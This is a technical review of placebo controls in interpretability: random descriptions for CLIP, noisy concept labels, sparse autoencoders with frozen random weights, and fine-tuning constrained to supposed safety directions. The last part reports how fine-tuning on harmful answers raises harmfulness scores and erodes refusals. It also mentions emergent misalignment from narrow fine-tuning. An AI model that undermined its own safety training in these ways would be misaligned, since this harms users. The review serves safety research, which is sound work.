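Writing concept lists by hand is slow, so some researchers generate them with a language model. They use the lists with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. CLIP classifies a photograph by picking the class whose name is most similar to it. Adding descriptions to the name, as in "a waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging their similarities to the photograph improves accuracy a little. It also seems to explain the decision, since a user can see which descriptions fit the image.

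Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and strings such as "jmhj". They also tried several other replacements, with these average accuracies over eight datasets:

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3 |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6 |
| Random words and characters | 58.6 |
| Random GPT-3 descriptions, the same for all classes | 58.2 |
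| The class's descriptions with their words shuffled | 57.6 |
| Random GPT-3 descriptions, different for each class | 56.8 |
| The descriptions of another class | 55.0 |

No training takes place here, so the gain can't come from regularization. Roth and colleagues attribute most of it to averaging over several phrasings. The table also shows how much a conclusion can depend on the placebo, since real descriptions seem to add 3.5 points when compared with another class's descriptions and nothing when compared with random words.

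Descriptions of another class pull a class towards the wrong images. Random descriptions that differ between classes add a separate error to each class's score. Using five times as many random descriptions averages out most of this error and raises accuracy from 56.8 to 58.0 percent. Random text shared by all classes shifts their scores similarly, so it hardly affects which class scores highest.

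The real descriptions still changed more of CLIP's individual decisions than the random words did, for better and for worse. Combining both kinds of text worked better than either alone. Naming the general subject of the images helped more clearly. Adding "land use" to the names of satellite image classes raised accuracy from 40.8 to 48.9 percent. For photographs of meals, accuracy was 84.7 percent with the word "food" and 79.4 percent with "breed", which was borrowed from a dataset of pets. Unlike random words, the general subject can clarify what an ambiguous class name means.

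Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found that the effect of replacing meaningful descriptions with random words depends on the strength of the constraint, here the number of descriptions, $K$. They compared each image with $K$ short descriptions and trained a linear probe on the $K$ similarity scores. With 512 descriptions, the probe classified birds as well using random words as it did using GPT-3's descriptions. Accuracy with random words fell little at 256 descriptions but sharply at 64.

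Linear algebra explains most of this. CLIP represents an image as a list $\mathbf{v}$ of 512 numbers, which we can scale to length one. If each row of a table $\mathbf{T}$ represents one description in the same way, the similarity scores are $\mathbf{s}=\mathbf{T}\mathbf{v}$. Random texts tend to point in nearly perpendicular directions, so with 512 of them $\mathbf{T}$ has an inverse and $\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{T}^{-1}\mathbf{s}$. The scores then contain everything in the image representation, and a linear probe on $\mathbf{s}$ can compute exactly what a linear probe on $\mathbf{v}$ can. The layer is therefore not a bottleneck, even though it has 512 readable names. With 64 descriptions, the probe can use only 64 of the 512 dimensions, and it matters a great deal which ones.

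A placebo at $K=512$ would suggest that descriptions do not improve accuracy, and one at $K=64$ that they improve it a lot. Both conclusions are correct for their own setting. Yan and colleagues then searched for a small set of useful descriptions, and with 32 of them identified 200 bird species with 60 percent accuracy. An experimenter should run the placebo at several constraint strengths, including one that clearly reduces accuracy.

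### Placebos that are too harsh or too mild

When random noise in concept labels is used as a placebo, the noise itself can greatly reduce accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each yes/no concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. On birds, accuracy fell from 74.3 percent with clean labels to 50.4 percent with a fifth of them flipped and 4.0 percent with two fifths flipped. Errors in the concept labels alone did nearly as much damage as errors in both concept and species labels. Even when someone corrected every concept at test time, the model trained with two fifths flipped reached only 53.1 percent.

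Flipping labels independently removes their meaning, but it also gives photographs of the same species contradictory labels, which the network can't learn to predict reliably. The real concepts' apparent 70-point advantage over that model therefore can't be attributed to their meaning alone. Swapping whole codes among species would be a much fairer control because it would keep the labels consistent.

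The damage also depends on how much the design relies on its concept labels. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, withstand flipped labels much better than ordinary bottlenecks. They did especially well on a dataset of faces with only six concepts, which the paper attributes to their extra capacity. Because that capacity can carry useful information regardless of the labels, a small drop in performance under the placebo may reflect only the size of the bottleneck.

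Park and colleagues also found that an ordinary regularizer can make concepts more readable. They trained bottlenecks with sharpness-aware minimization, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. With clean bird labels, accuracy rose from 74.3 to 79.0 percent, and a score for how well the model's internal representations match the true concepts rose from 84.3 to 87.5.

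These cases suggest that an experimenter should compare the placebo's training accuracy with that of the real constraint and adjust the weight if they differ much. If the placebo does worse than the unconstrained model, an ordinary regularizer is the better comparison, as it was for VisFIS.

The random content should also resemble the real content in everything but meaning. Shrestha and colleagues drew their random scores uniformly between 0 and 1, while people usually mark a few regions as important and ignore the rest. Moving the human marks from one image to another would have kept that pattern. Their inverted cues, $1-s$, keep all the information in the original scores $s$, so they test the effect of wrong content rather than missing content. A single random draw can also be unusually good or bad. In Roth and colleagues' experiment with different random descriptions for each class, accuracy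 on satellite images averaged 36.8 percent and varied by about 4 points from draw to draw, so one draw could have made the advantage of the real descriptions look like 2 points or 11.

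## Comparing sparse autoencoder features with random features and tuned baselines

The controls from the image experiments also apply to sparse autoencoders. Researchers name the directions these autoencoders learn, then use them to classify text or steer a model. Random directions might work too, and so might an ordinary classifier with well-tuned regularization. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested tuned classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and Korznikov and colleagues tested random directions in February 2026.

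### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

An SAE's encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder holds their directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions on the same data as the full SAE. The first freezes the decoder at random directions and trains only the encoder. The second freezes the encoder's weights at random values, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, the soft-frozen version, lets the decoder directions move but pulls a direction back whenever its cosine similarity with its random starting value falls below 0.8.

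They compared the versions on reconstruction and three other tests. For interpretability, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate it. For sparse probing, a classifier detects a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five features that best separate examples with the concept from those without it. For causal editing, the experimenter replaces some of the SAE's values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

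The paper's summary compares the random versions with fully trained SAEs at 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The full results for one design, with 160 features active at a time in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, look less even:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
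| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to the data | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single random version matches the trained SAE on every test. The probing score of 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The editing score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which also produced the high interpretability score. Choosing the best of several noisy scores for each test also slightly favours the random versions.

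The frozen decoder that did best on probing is also only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they point more often where the activations vary most. Moreover, a probe uses only the strength of each feature, which comes from the encoder rather than the decoder, and this version's encoder was fully trained.

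The frozen random encoder is therefore the better control for probing. It scores 0.638, where guessing would score 0.5, and so keeps about 62 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. That is surprisingly high for an encoder that has learned almost nothing about which texts should activate a feature. Its features are less interpretable, though. Only about 30 percent score above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE's features average 0.90.

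### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to random, but it leaves a lot of room. Let $\mathbf{d}_0$ be a direction's starting value, with length one. The constraint allows

$$\mathbf{d}=0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0+0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_0$. In the 2,304 dimensions of these activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in size. Training can choose $\mathbf{u}$ to point almost exactly at a useful feature, which raises the similarity from 0.02 to about 0.6.

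Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 directions can reach a given true feature. That rules out an exact match, but the constraint always allows a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for editing.

The results at other limits suggest that the movement matters. With uniformly random directions that could not move, the SAE explained 43 percent of the variance. Allowing movement down to a cosine similarity of 0.95 raised this to 69 percent, and a limit of 0.8 raised it to 79 percent. Editing scores rose from 0.56 to 0.68 and then 0.73. A soft-frozen SAE is therefore better described as a constrained learner than as a placebo, and its success is weak evidence about random features.

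It may still be relevant to ordinary SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues found that a normal SAE's directions also stay near their starting values early in training. After 10 percent of training, most had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random start, and the SAE already explained 82 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end. If directions stay that close, the random seed determines a large part of each one, however it is later labeled. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports similar evidence from runs with little compute, where reconstruction seemed to have converged but directions from different seeds were barely more alike than random ones.

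*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) partly answers the claim that random directions do as well as trained ones. It trained SAEs with random decoders alongside normal ones and let the number of active features vary. In every setting, the trained SAEs reconstructed the activations better with fewer active features. In one setting, the random-decoder SAE used 1,177 features per token, more than twice as many as the densest trained SAE in the paper. Korznikov and colleagues held the number of active features equal, and the better of their frozen decoders still left 43 percent of the variance unexplained, nearly three times as much as the trained SAE. Trained directions therefore reconstruct activations better than random ones, but this doesn't show that the trained directions are meaningful.

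### Tests that barely respond to training

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison in a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 on editing there, and the random versions scored 0.48 to 0.52. But the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In one Llama run, a frozen version explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet still scored 0.485. The trained SAEs hardly edited anything in these two settings, so the similar scores are little evidence that random features work as well as trained ones.

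Probing has a different problem, which is that its scores vary with the random seed. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different seeds to find how large a difference between two single scores must be to be reliable. For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, which is more than the 0.03 gap between the trained and random SAEs. For five features it was 0.012, and the trained SAE beat the best random version by 0.052. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three training runs, which reduces this noise, but the runs also differ from one another in ways that Chanin's threshold doesn't cover.

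Across two SAE designs and three settings, the trained SAE's advantage over the best random version on one-feature probing ranged from 0.002 to 0.077. The fully trained SAE did significantly better than a random version in 41 of 60 tests on probing and editing. The random versions therefore did not match the trained SAE, although the gaps are smaller than most SAE users would probably have guessed.

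Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known. With 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE detected single true features with over 99 percent accuracy, yet the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A near-perfect probing score therefore can't distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one. Two other common SAE scores fell as training continued. Chanin found the newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, the most reliable, with a threshold of 0.004 for one feature. Running the frozen versions on it would be a much more sensitive test.

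Another control is to randomize the language model itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared SAEs trained on normal Pythia models with SAEs trained on models with random weights. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE got similar scores for interpretability and reconstruction. A random model still receives real text, so its activations depend on which words are present, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Such a feature is not evidence of what a model has learned. This result casts more doubt on interpretability scores than the soft-frozen result does, because the language model was never trained.

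### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and combining about 20 of them in each example. The dictionary size and number of active features in their SAEs matched the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

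When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered 3. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. The same three designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones.

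TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9 percent of equally common features and 43 percent of unequally common ones. It allows exactly 20 active features in each example, while BatchTopK only requires an average of 20 across a batch. The task was therefore possible, and a small change to the sparsity constraint was enough to turn near-total failure into near-total success on equally common features. This advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where frozen versions of TopK again came close to the trained one.

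The artificial features were independent, unlike real concepts, but the same ranking appeared on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. The rare features are the main concern for safety researchers, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss them. A direction for some unusual harmful behaviour could easily be among those it misses.

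### SAE probes against tuned classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE features help build better classifiers. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a news headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to them.

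The competing methods, which all used the original activations, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each method and chose among them using validation data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

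A probe that wins on some tasks may still be useless if nobody can tell in advance which tasks those are. They therefore imagined someone who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on the test. If $P$ is the set of ordinary methods, the value of SAE probes is

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P\,\cup\,\text{SAE}}-\mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P}.$$

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This result alone is unsurprising, because a helpful basis matters least when there is plenty of data.

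Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average improvement from SAE probes when they reduced the training data to as few as two examples or when they varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. These harder conditions should have favoured SAEs. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and SAE probes didn't help even though the procedure chose them by default in such ties.

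They also tested eight tasks in which the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language. The one SAE probe they tested on these tasks usually did worse than logistic regression. For detecting the phrase "living room", one feature with a fitting description had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. They then had a language model rank eight features for this task by how relevant their descriptions were. The feature ranked last, described as concerning scientific experiments, had the highest AUC on French text.

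As in the 100-value example, an L1 penalty on SAE features can beat an L2 penalty only if a concept needs few of those features. The SAE must also have kept the relevant information. SAE probes improved as they used more features, and probes did better on SAEs with more active features. Both results suggest that the concepts were spread over many features or that the sparser SAEs had discarded something useful.

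Artificial data can separate these explanations. In *SynthSAEBench*, every concept is a single true feature, so a suitable sparse basis exists by construction. Probes trained directly on the activations reached an average F1 score of 0.974, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The best SAE reached about 0.88 because it had not found the basis well enough. However, the direct probes were trained on two million examples, so this result doesn't show how the two methods would compare when labels are scarce.

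### Why label noise gave different results for images and text

Kantamneni and colleagues also flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels. Logistic regression did better on average than an SAE probe with 128 features, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that SAE features protected an image classifier from wrong labels. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the different results.

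One is the classifier's regularization, which Zhang and colleagues didn't tune. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the strength of the L2 penalty on validation data. Those data also had wrong labels, but this does less harm than it might seem. If the classes are balanced and each label is flipped with probability $\eta$, the expected validation score is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{noisy}}=\tfrac12+(1-2\eta)\big(\mathrm{AUC}-\tfrac12\big).$$

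With 40 percent of labels flipped, true values of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.58 and 0.56. The better setting still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin, until the noise reaches 50 percent and the labels contain no information.

The noise level matters too, but noise percentages aren't directly comparable between the experiments. In the image experiment with 90 percent wrong labels, a probe that copies the labels of similar training images would be right only about 10 percent of the time. With two classes and 40 percent of labels flipped, such a probe would be right 60 percent of the time. The image experiment therefore left much more room for any regularizer to help. Its SAE features gained 11.5 points at 90 percent noise but only 0.4 at 30 percent.

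The studies also differed in their models and their use of the SAE. Zhang and colleagues gave their image classifier all of the SAE's features, while Kantamneni and colleagues used the noisy labels to pick 128 of about 16,000 features from a language model. If each class had 512 training examples and every feature had a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would make the class averages of about 128 irrelevant features differ by at least 0.17. Flipping 40 percent of the labels would shrink a real difference of 0.5 to 0.1, so the selection step would usually miss that feature.

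Differences in regularization seem the most likely main cause, but the published results can't confirm it. Two experiments could test this with little compute. One would tune the weight decay of Zhang and colleagues' probes, and the other would remove the tuning from Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression. If the SAE's advantage disappeared in the first experiment and appeared in the second, the SAE would be substituting for ordinary regularization.

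One result on real label errors looks better for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that responds to ungrammatical text and often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote differed from the label on 25 percent of them. On those sentences, the single feature matched the vote more often than a probe with 128 features, which matched it more often than logistic regression.

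But all three classifiers had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the single feature's gains on mislabelled sentences must have come with losses on correctly labelled ones. We would expect this trade-off from any classifier that fits its training labels less closely, whether or not people can interpret it. The researchers also found the labelling problem using logistic regression, by examining the sentences where its predictions differed most from the labels.

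### Positive results for SAE probes

Two earlier studies found that SAE probes outperformed ordinary ones. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage on a dataset about biological weapons, and Gallifant and colleagues reported gains on safety-related tasks. Both studies combined each feature's values across all the words in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last word.

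Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes combine information across words on 60 of their datasets. This raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary last-word probes from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. When the ordinary probes could also combine words, by learning how much weight to put on each one, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent. More than half of the apparent benefit had come from reading the whole text.

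*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against explaining the whole disagreement this way. The studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines, so both kinds of result could be correct. The survey recommends varying the features and the method of combining words while keeping the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed. Kantamneni and colleagues did test another of Gallifant and colleagues' changes, rounding each feature to on or off, and it made their SAE probes worse.

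Later evidence has mostly supported the negative result. On eight text datasets, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that probes on SAE features and probes on the original activations both reached 92.21 percent accuracy. A slower method that solves for the best sparse code separately for each text reached 92.38 percent. It was the only unsupervised method in the comparison to beat ordinary probes, but its 0.17-point improvement is about as large as the reported uncertainty. Better sparse codes may therefore improve on SAE features, but only slightly on tasks like these.

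### Whether more readable SAEs steer better

Researchers also use SAE features to steer a model, by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text. If interpretability made features more useful, more interpretable SAEs should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from its description. They measured steering by having another model rate whether the output included the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

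They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of SAE pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 percent of the time.

Sparsity may explain part of this link, because a sparser SAE could be both easier to read and better at steering without one causing the other. Among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features, $\tau$ was 0.54, but at 520 it was $-0.22$. Averaged over comparisons at equal sparsity, $\tau$ fell to 0.17, and the interval included zero.

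Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, which raised the average steering score for Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2. Interpretability no longer predicted the improvement ($\tau = -0.07$), and they conclude that it is at best irrelevant for the most effective features.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. They correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage gain, not its final score. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100 percent, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.36 gains 80 percent but ends with a much higher score. More interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection even if their percentage gains are no larger.

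Better labels may also help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of these sites, steering with the matched features scored about as well as a published LoRA result on AxBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, but lower than asking the model to mention the topic. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on AxBench's usual concepts, so the topics were probably easier and the comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair. Very sparse SAEs had no great advantage in these tests, which fits poorly with the idea that steering works because sparsity makes features readable.

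An ordinary regularizer can make an SAE more useful for steering without making its features more interpretable. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights, using activations from a very small language model. Steering success rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent of attempts, while the average interpretability score hardly changed. The correlation between a feature's interpretability score and its steering success strengthened, but only to 0.14.

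These rates leave out features without a valid description. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, but 115 of the 300 sampled with the penalty did not, and Jedryszek and Crook didn't steer those. If every attempt to steer them had failed, the success rate with the penalty would have been 8.0 percent, hardly better than 6.3 percent.

The penalty also deactivated about 90 percent of the dictionary's 16,384 features, leaving some 1,700 usable. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from this smaller size. Training an SAE with 1,700 features and no penalty would test this, but they left that to future work.

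## Fine-tuning restricted to safety directions: direction or size of the update

*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a chat model's answers. Fine-tuning data rarely contain requests the model should refuse. In a set of mathematics problems, for example, every answer starts by helping, so each one may make the model slightly more likely to start that way, and no example has the opposite effect.

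If refusals depend on a few directions in the weights or activations, a developer could protect them by controlling what an update does along those directions. Existing methods do this in nearly opposite ways. When an update strays too far from its safety directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them, while SaLoRA keeps updates perpendicular to the model's safety features. SafeLoRA and SaLoRA both report safer models. These results don't strictly conflict, because the methods find their directions differently. But both methods also make the update smaller by discarding part of it, and that alone might protect refusals.

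### Measuring and matching the strength of a constraint

To rule out that explanation, an experimenter has to measure how strong the constraint is. Let $\Delta$ be the change that ordinary fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. Its norm, $\|\Delta\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With LoRA, the experimenter has to multiply the two thin matrices before taking the norm, because doubling one and halving the other changes their separate norms but not the update.

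If the constraint projects the update onto certain directions, another measure is the share of its energy (its squared norm) that remains,

$$E=\frac{\|P\Delta\|_F^2}{\|\Delta\|_F^2},$$

where $P$ is the projection matrix. A random set of $k$ directions out of $M$ keeps a share of $k/M$ on average.

The norm and the energy share describe the weights, and equally large changes to the weights can affect behaviour very differently. The KL distance compares the models' outputs instead:

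$$D=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_v p_0(v\mid x)\log\frac{p_0(v\mid x)}{p(v\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a passage of text, $v$ is a possible next word fragment, and $p_0$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give it. It is better to measure the KL distance on ordinary text or the task's own prompts than on harmful requests. On harmful requests, a small distance means that the model still refuses, so matching two methods there would remove the difference in safety that the experiment should explain. Training loss, another measure, shows how much of the task the model has learned but doesn't reflect changes that don't affect the task.

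These measures can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose one method keeps a random half of the directions, so that $E=0.5$, and a comparison run multiplies the whole update by $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$. Both updates have the same norm. The projected update goes half of the way along $\Delta$, because $\langle P\Delta,\Delta\rangle=\|P\Delta\|_F^2=0.5\,\|\Delta\|_F^2$. The scaled update goes 71 percent of the way and will usually fit the task better. Multiplying by 0.5 instead would match the progress along $\Delta$ but give the comparison run a smaller norm.

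A single run with an ordinary regularizer rarely matches the constraint's strength, so the experimenter should run the regularizer at several settings and interpolate. For example, suppose a constraint based on safety directions leaves 8 percent of answers unsafe at a KL distance of 0.10. Runs with a plain KL penalty leave 6 percent unsafe at a distance of 0.06 and 14 percent at 0.14, which gives an interpolated value of about 10 percent at 0.10. The directions then account for a reduction of about 2 percentage points. If that advantage remains when the experimenter matches the runs on training loss instead, a difference in strength is unlikely to explain it.

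### Removing the supposed safety directions

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety directions in the weights are special. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between a chat model and its base model, $\Delta_{\text{align}}=W_{\text{chat}}-W_{\text{base}}$. A singular value decomposition ranks perpendicular directions by how much of this difference lies along them. With the top $k$ directions as the columns of $U_k$, they either kept or removed the matching part of a later fine-tuning update $\Delta$:

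$$W_{\text{keep}}=W_{\text{chat}}+U_kU_k^\top\Delta,\qquad W_{\text{remove}}=W_{\text{chat}}+(I-U_kU_k^\top)\Delta.$$

They also ran two random controls. One picks $k$ of the singular directions of $\Delta_{\text{align}}$ at random instead of taking the top ones, and the other takes its directions from a random matrix. The five models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score answers to harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5.

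The first fine-tuning runs used either mathematics alone or harmful answers alone. All three sets of directions kept the same share of the update's energy, but the top directions had more effect on behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful answers raised its score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the top quarter of directions gave 2.34, and keeping a random quarter gave 1.91. The top directions also improved useful learning more. Mathematics training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 13 to 36 percent, and the top quarter alone gave 21 percent, compared with 16 or 17 percent for random quarters. Matching updates by energy is therefore a poor way to match the strength of their effects.

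The harder test used one dataset with 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, while mathematics accuracy fell faster. If the top directions were specific to safety, removing them should have reduced harmfulness more than usefulness. The paper's tables give figures for keeping directions instead of removing them. Each entry below is mathematics accuracy in percent, followed by the harmfulness score.

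| Model | Before fine-tuning | Whole update | Top half kept | Random half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 / 2.80 | 37 / 3.60 | 25 / 3.05 | 22 / 3.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 60 / 2.16 | 52 / 1.79 | 52 / 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 1.47 | 73 / 1.99 | 65 / 1.69 | 64 / 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 1.96 | 75 / 1.60 | 75 / 1.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 / 1.74 | 30 / 3.08 | 25 / 2.15 | 25 / 2.15 |

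On average, the top half kept 37 percent of the gain in mathematics and 38 percent of the rise in harmfulness, while the random half kept 33 and 29 percent. The top directions kept slightly more of both, with no sign that they separate good learning from bad. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that constraints of this kind may "regulate the magnitude of behavior change, but not its direction or valence". In the two Qwen models they checked for side effects, the projections hardly changed general knowledge or how often the models refused harmless requests.

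The result is limited because the difference between a chat model and its base model includes everything chat training taught, such as following instructions and laying out an answer, so its top directions may not be the best candidates for safety. Ponkshe and colleagues addressed this by giving two base models safety training only, and got similar results. But the safety training was weak. Their version of Llama-2-7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, against 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat model, so it had little safety to protect. Contaminated fine-tuning raised its score only to 3.89.

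They also projected each update after training had ended. Training under a constraint can lead a model to fit the data in a different way, so the results could be better or worse. And they didn't try shrinking the whole update by a constant factor, which would be the simplest regularizer to compare with.

The energy share matters because it can be much lower than the stated share of directions. For Llama-2-7B and the mixed data, keeping 99 percent of the directions cut the rise in harmfulness by a quarter, even when the directions were random. This may be because Ponkshe and colleagues set $k$ as a share of the matrix's smaller side. Some matrices in this model have 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, so 99 percent means 4,055 directions out of 11,008, and a random set of that size keeps only 37 percent of the energy.

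Other work reports that safety does occupy a small subspace. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a correction along 20 directions was enough to restore a model's safety after harmful fine-tuning. The two results are compatible, because a few directions may be enough to restore refusals even if other abilities also depend on them. Ponkshe and colleagues make the same distinction about steering.

In another case, the choice of directions clearly mattered, though these were directions in the activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Removing a subspace associated with a harmful persona from the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented this broader harm. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate of harmful answers at 99 percent of its usual level.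 The experiment didn't match the share of the activations that each subspace carried, so the two probably differed in strength. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients changed nothing, which fits the results of Ponkshe and colleagues.

### Starting LoRA from SAE directions

SAILS, which starts LoRA from SAE directions, aims instead to teach a base model to refuse, using 11,532 examples of safe dialogue, so the model needs to learn more rather than less. Wang and colleagues reported in December 2025 that 99.6 percent of Gemma-2-9B's answers were safe after SAILS, compared with 92.4 percent after plain LoRA and 98.2 percent for Google's chat version. On Llama-3.1-8B, 99.2 percent were safe after SAILS and 92.0 percent after plain LoRA.

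They ran several ablations on Gemma-2-2B, changing one part of the method at a time:

| Run | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, rank 16 | 87.6 |
| SAILS, rank 16, layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8 |
| SAILS, layer 5 only | 95.4 |
| SAILS, layer 20 only | 96.2 |
| SAILS, all 26 layers | 92.4 |
| SAILS, rank 1 | 86.2 |
| SAILS, rank 8 | 92.2 |
| SAILS, rank 32 | 92.4 |
| SAILS, SAE with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 | 94.6 |

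As with MonoLoRA, the placebo is missing: none of these runs started from random perpendicular directions of the same scale.

The layer-5 result fits poorly with the claim that safety features caused the gain. Wang and colleagues found that the SAE features of layers 0 to 6 hardly distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, yet directions from layer 5 alone produced 7.8 of the 9.2 points gained. If the features' content mattered most, layer 5 should have been one of the worst layers to use. A plain LoRA run on layer 5 would help interpret the result, but the paper doesn't include one.

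A nonzero start can change training by itself. Write the LoRA update as $sAB$, where $A$ is the outer matrix and $s$ a fixed multiplier, and let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix. The gradients for the two thin matrices are

$$\nabla_A=s\,GB^\top,\qquad \nabla_B=s\,A^\top G.$$

LoRA usually starts with $A=0$, so $B$ receives no training signal on the first step, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains. SAILS sets $A$ to 0.1 times a set of perpendicular safety directions, so $B$ can learn from the first step.

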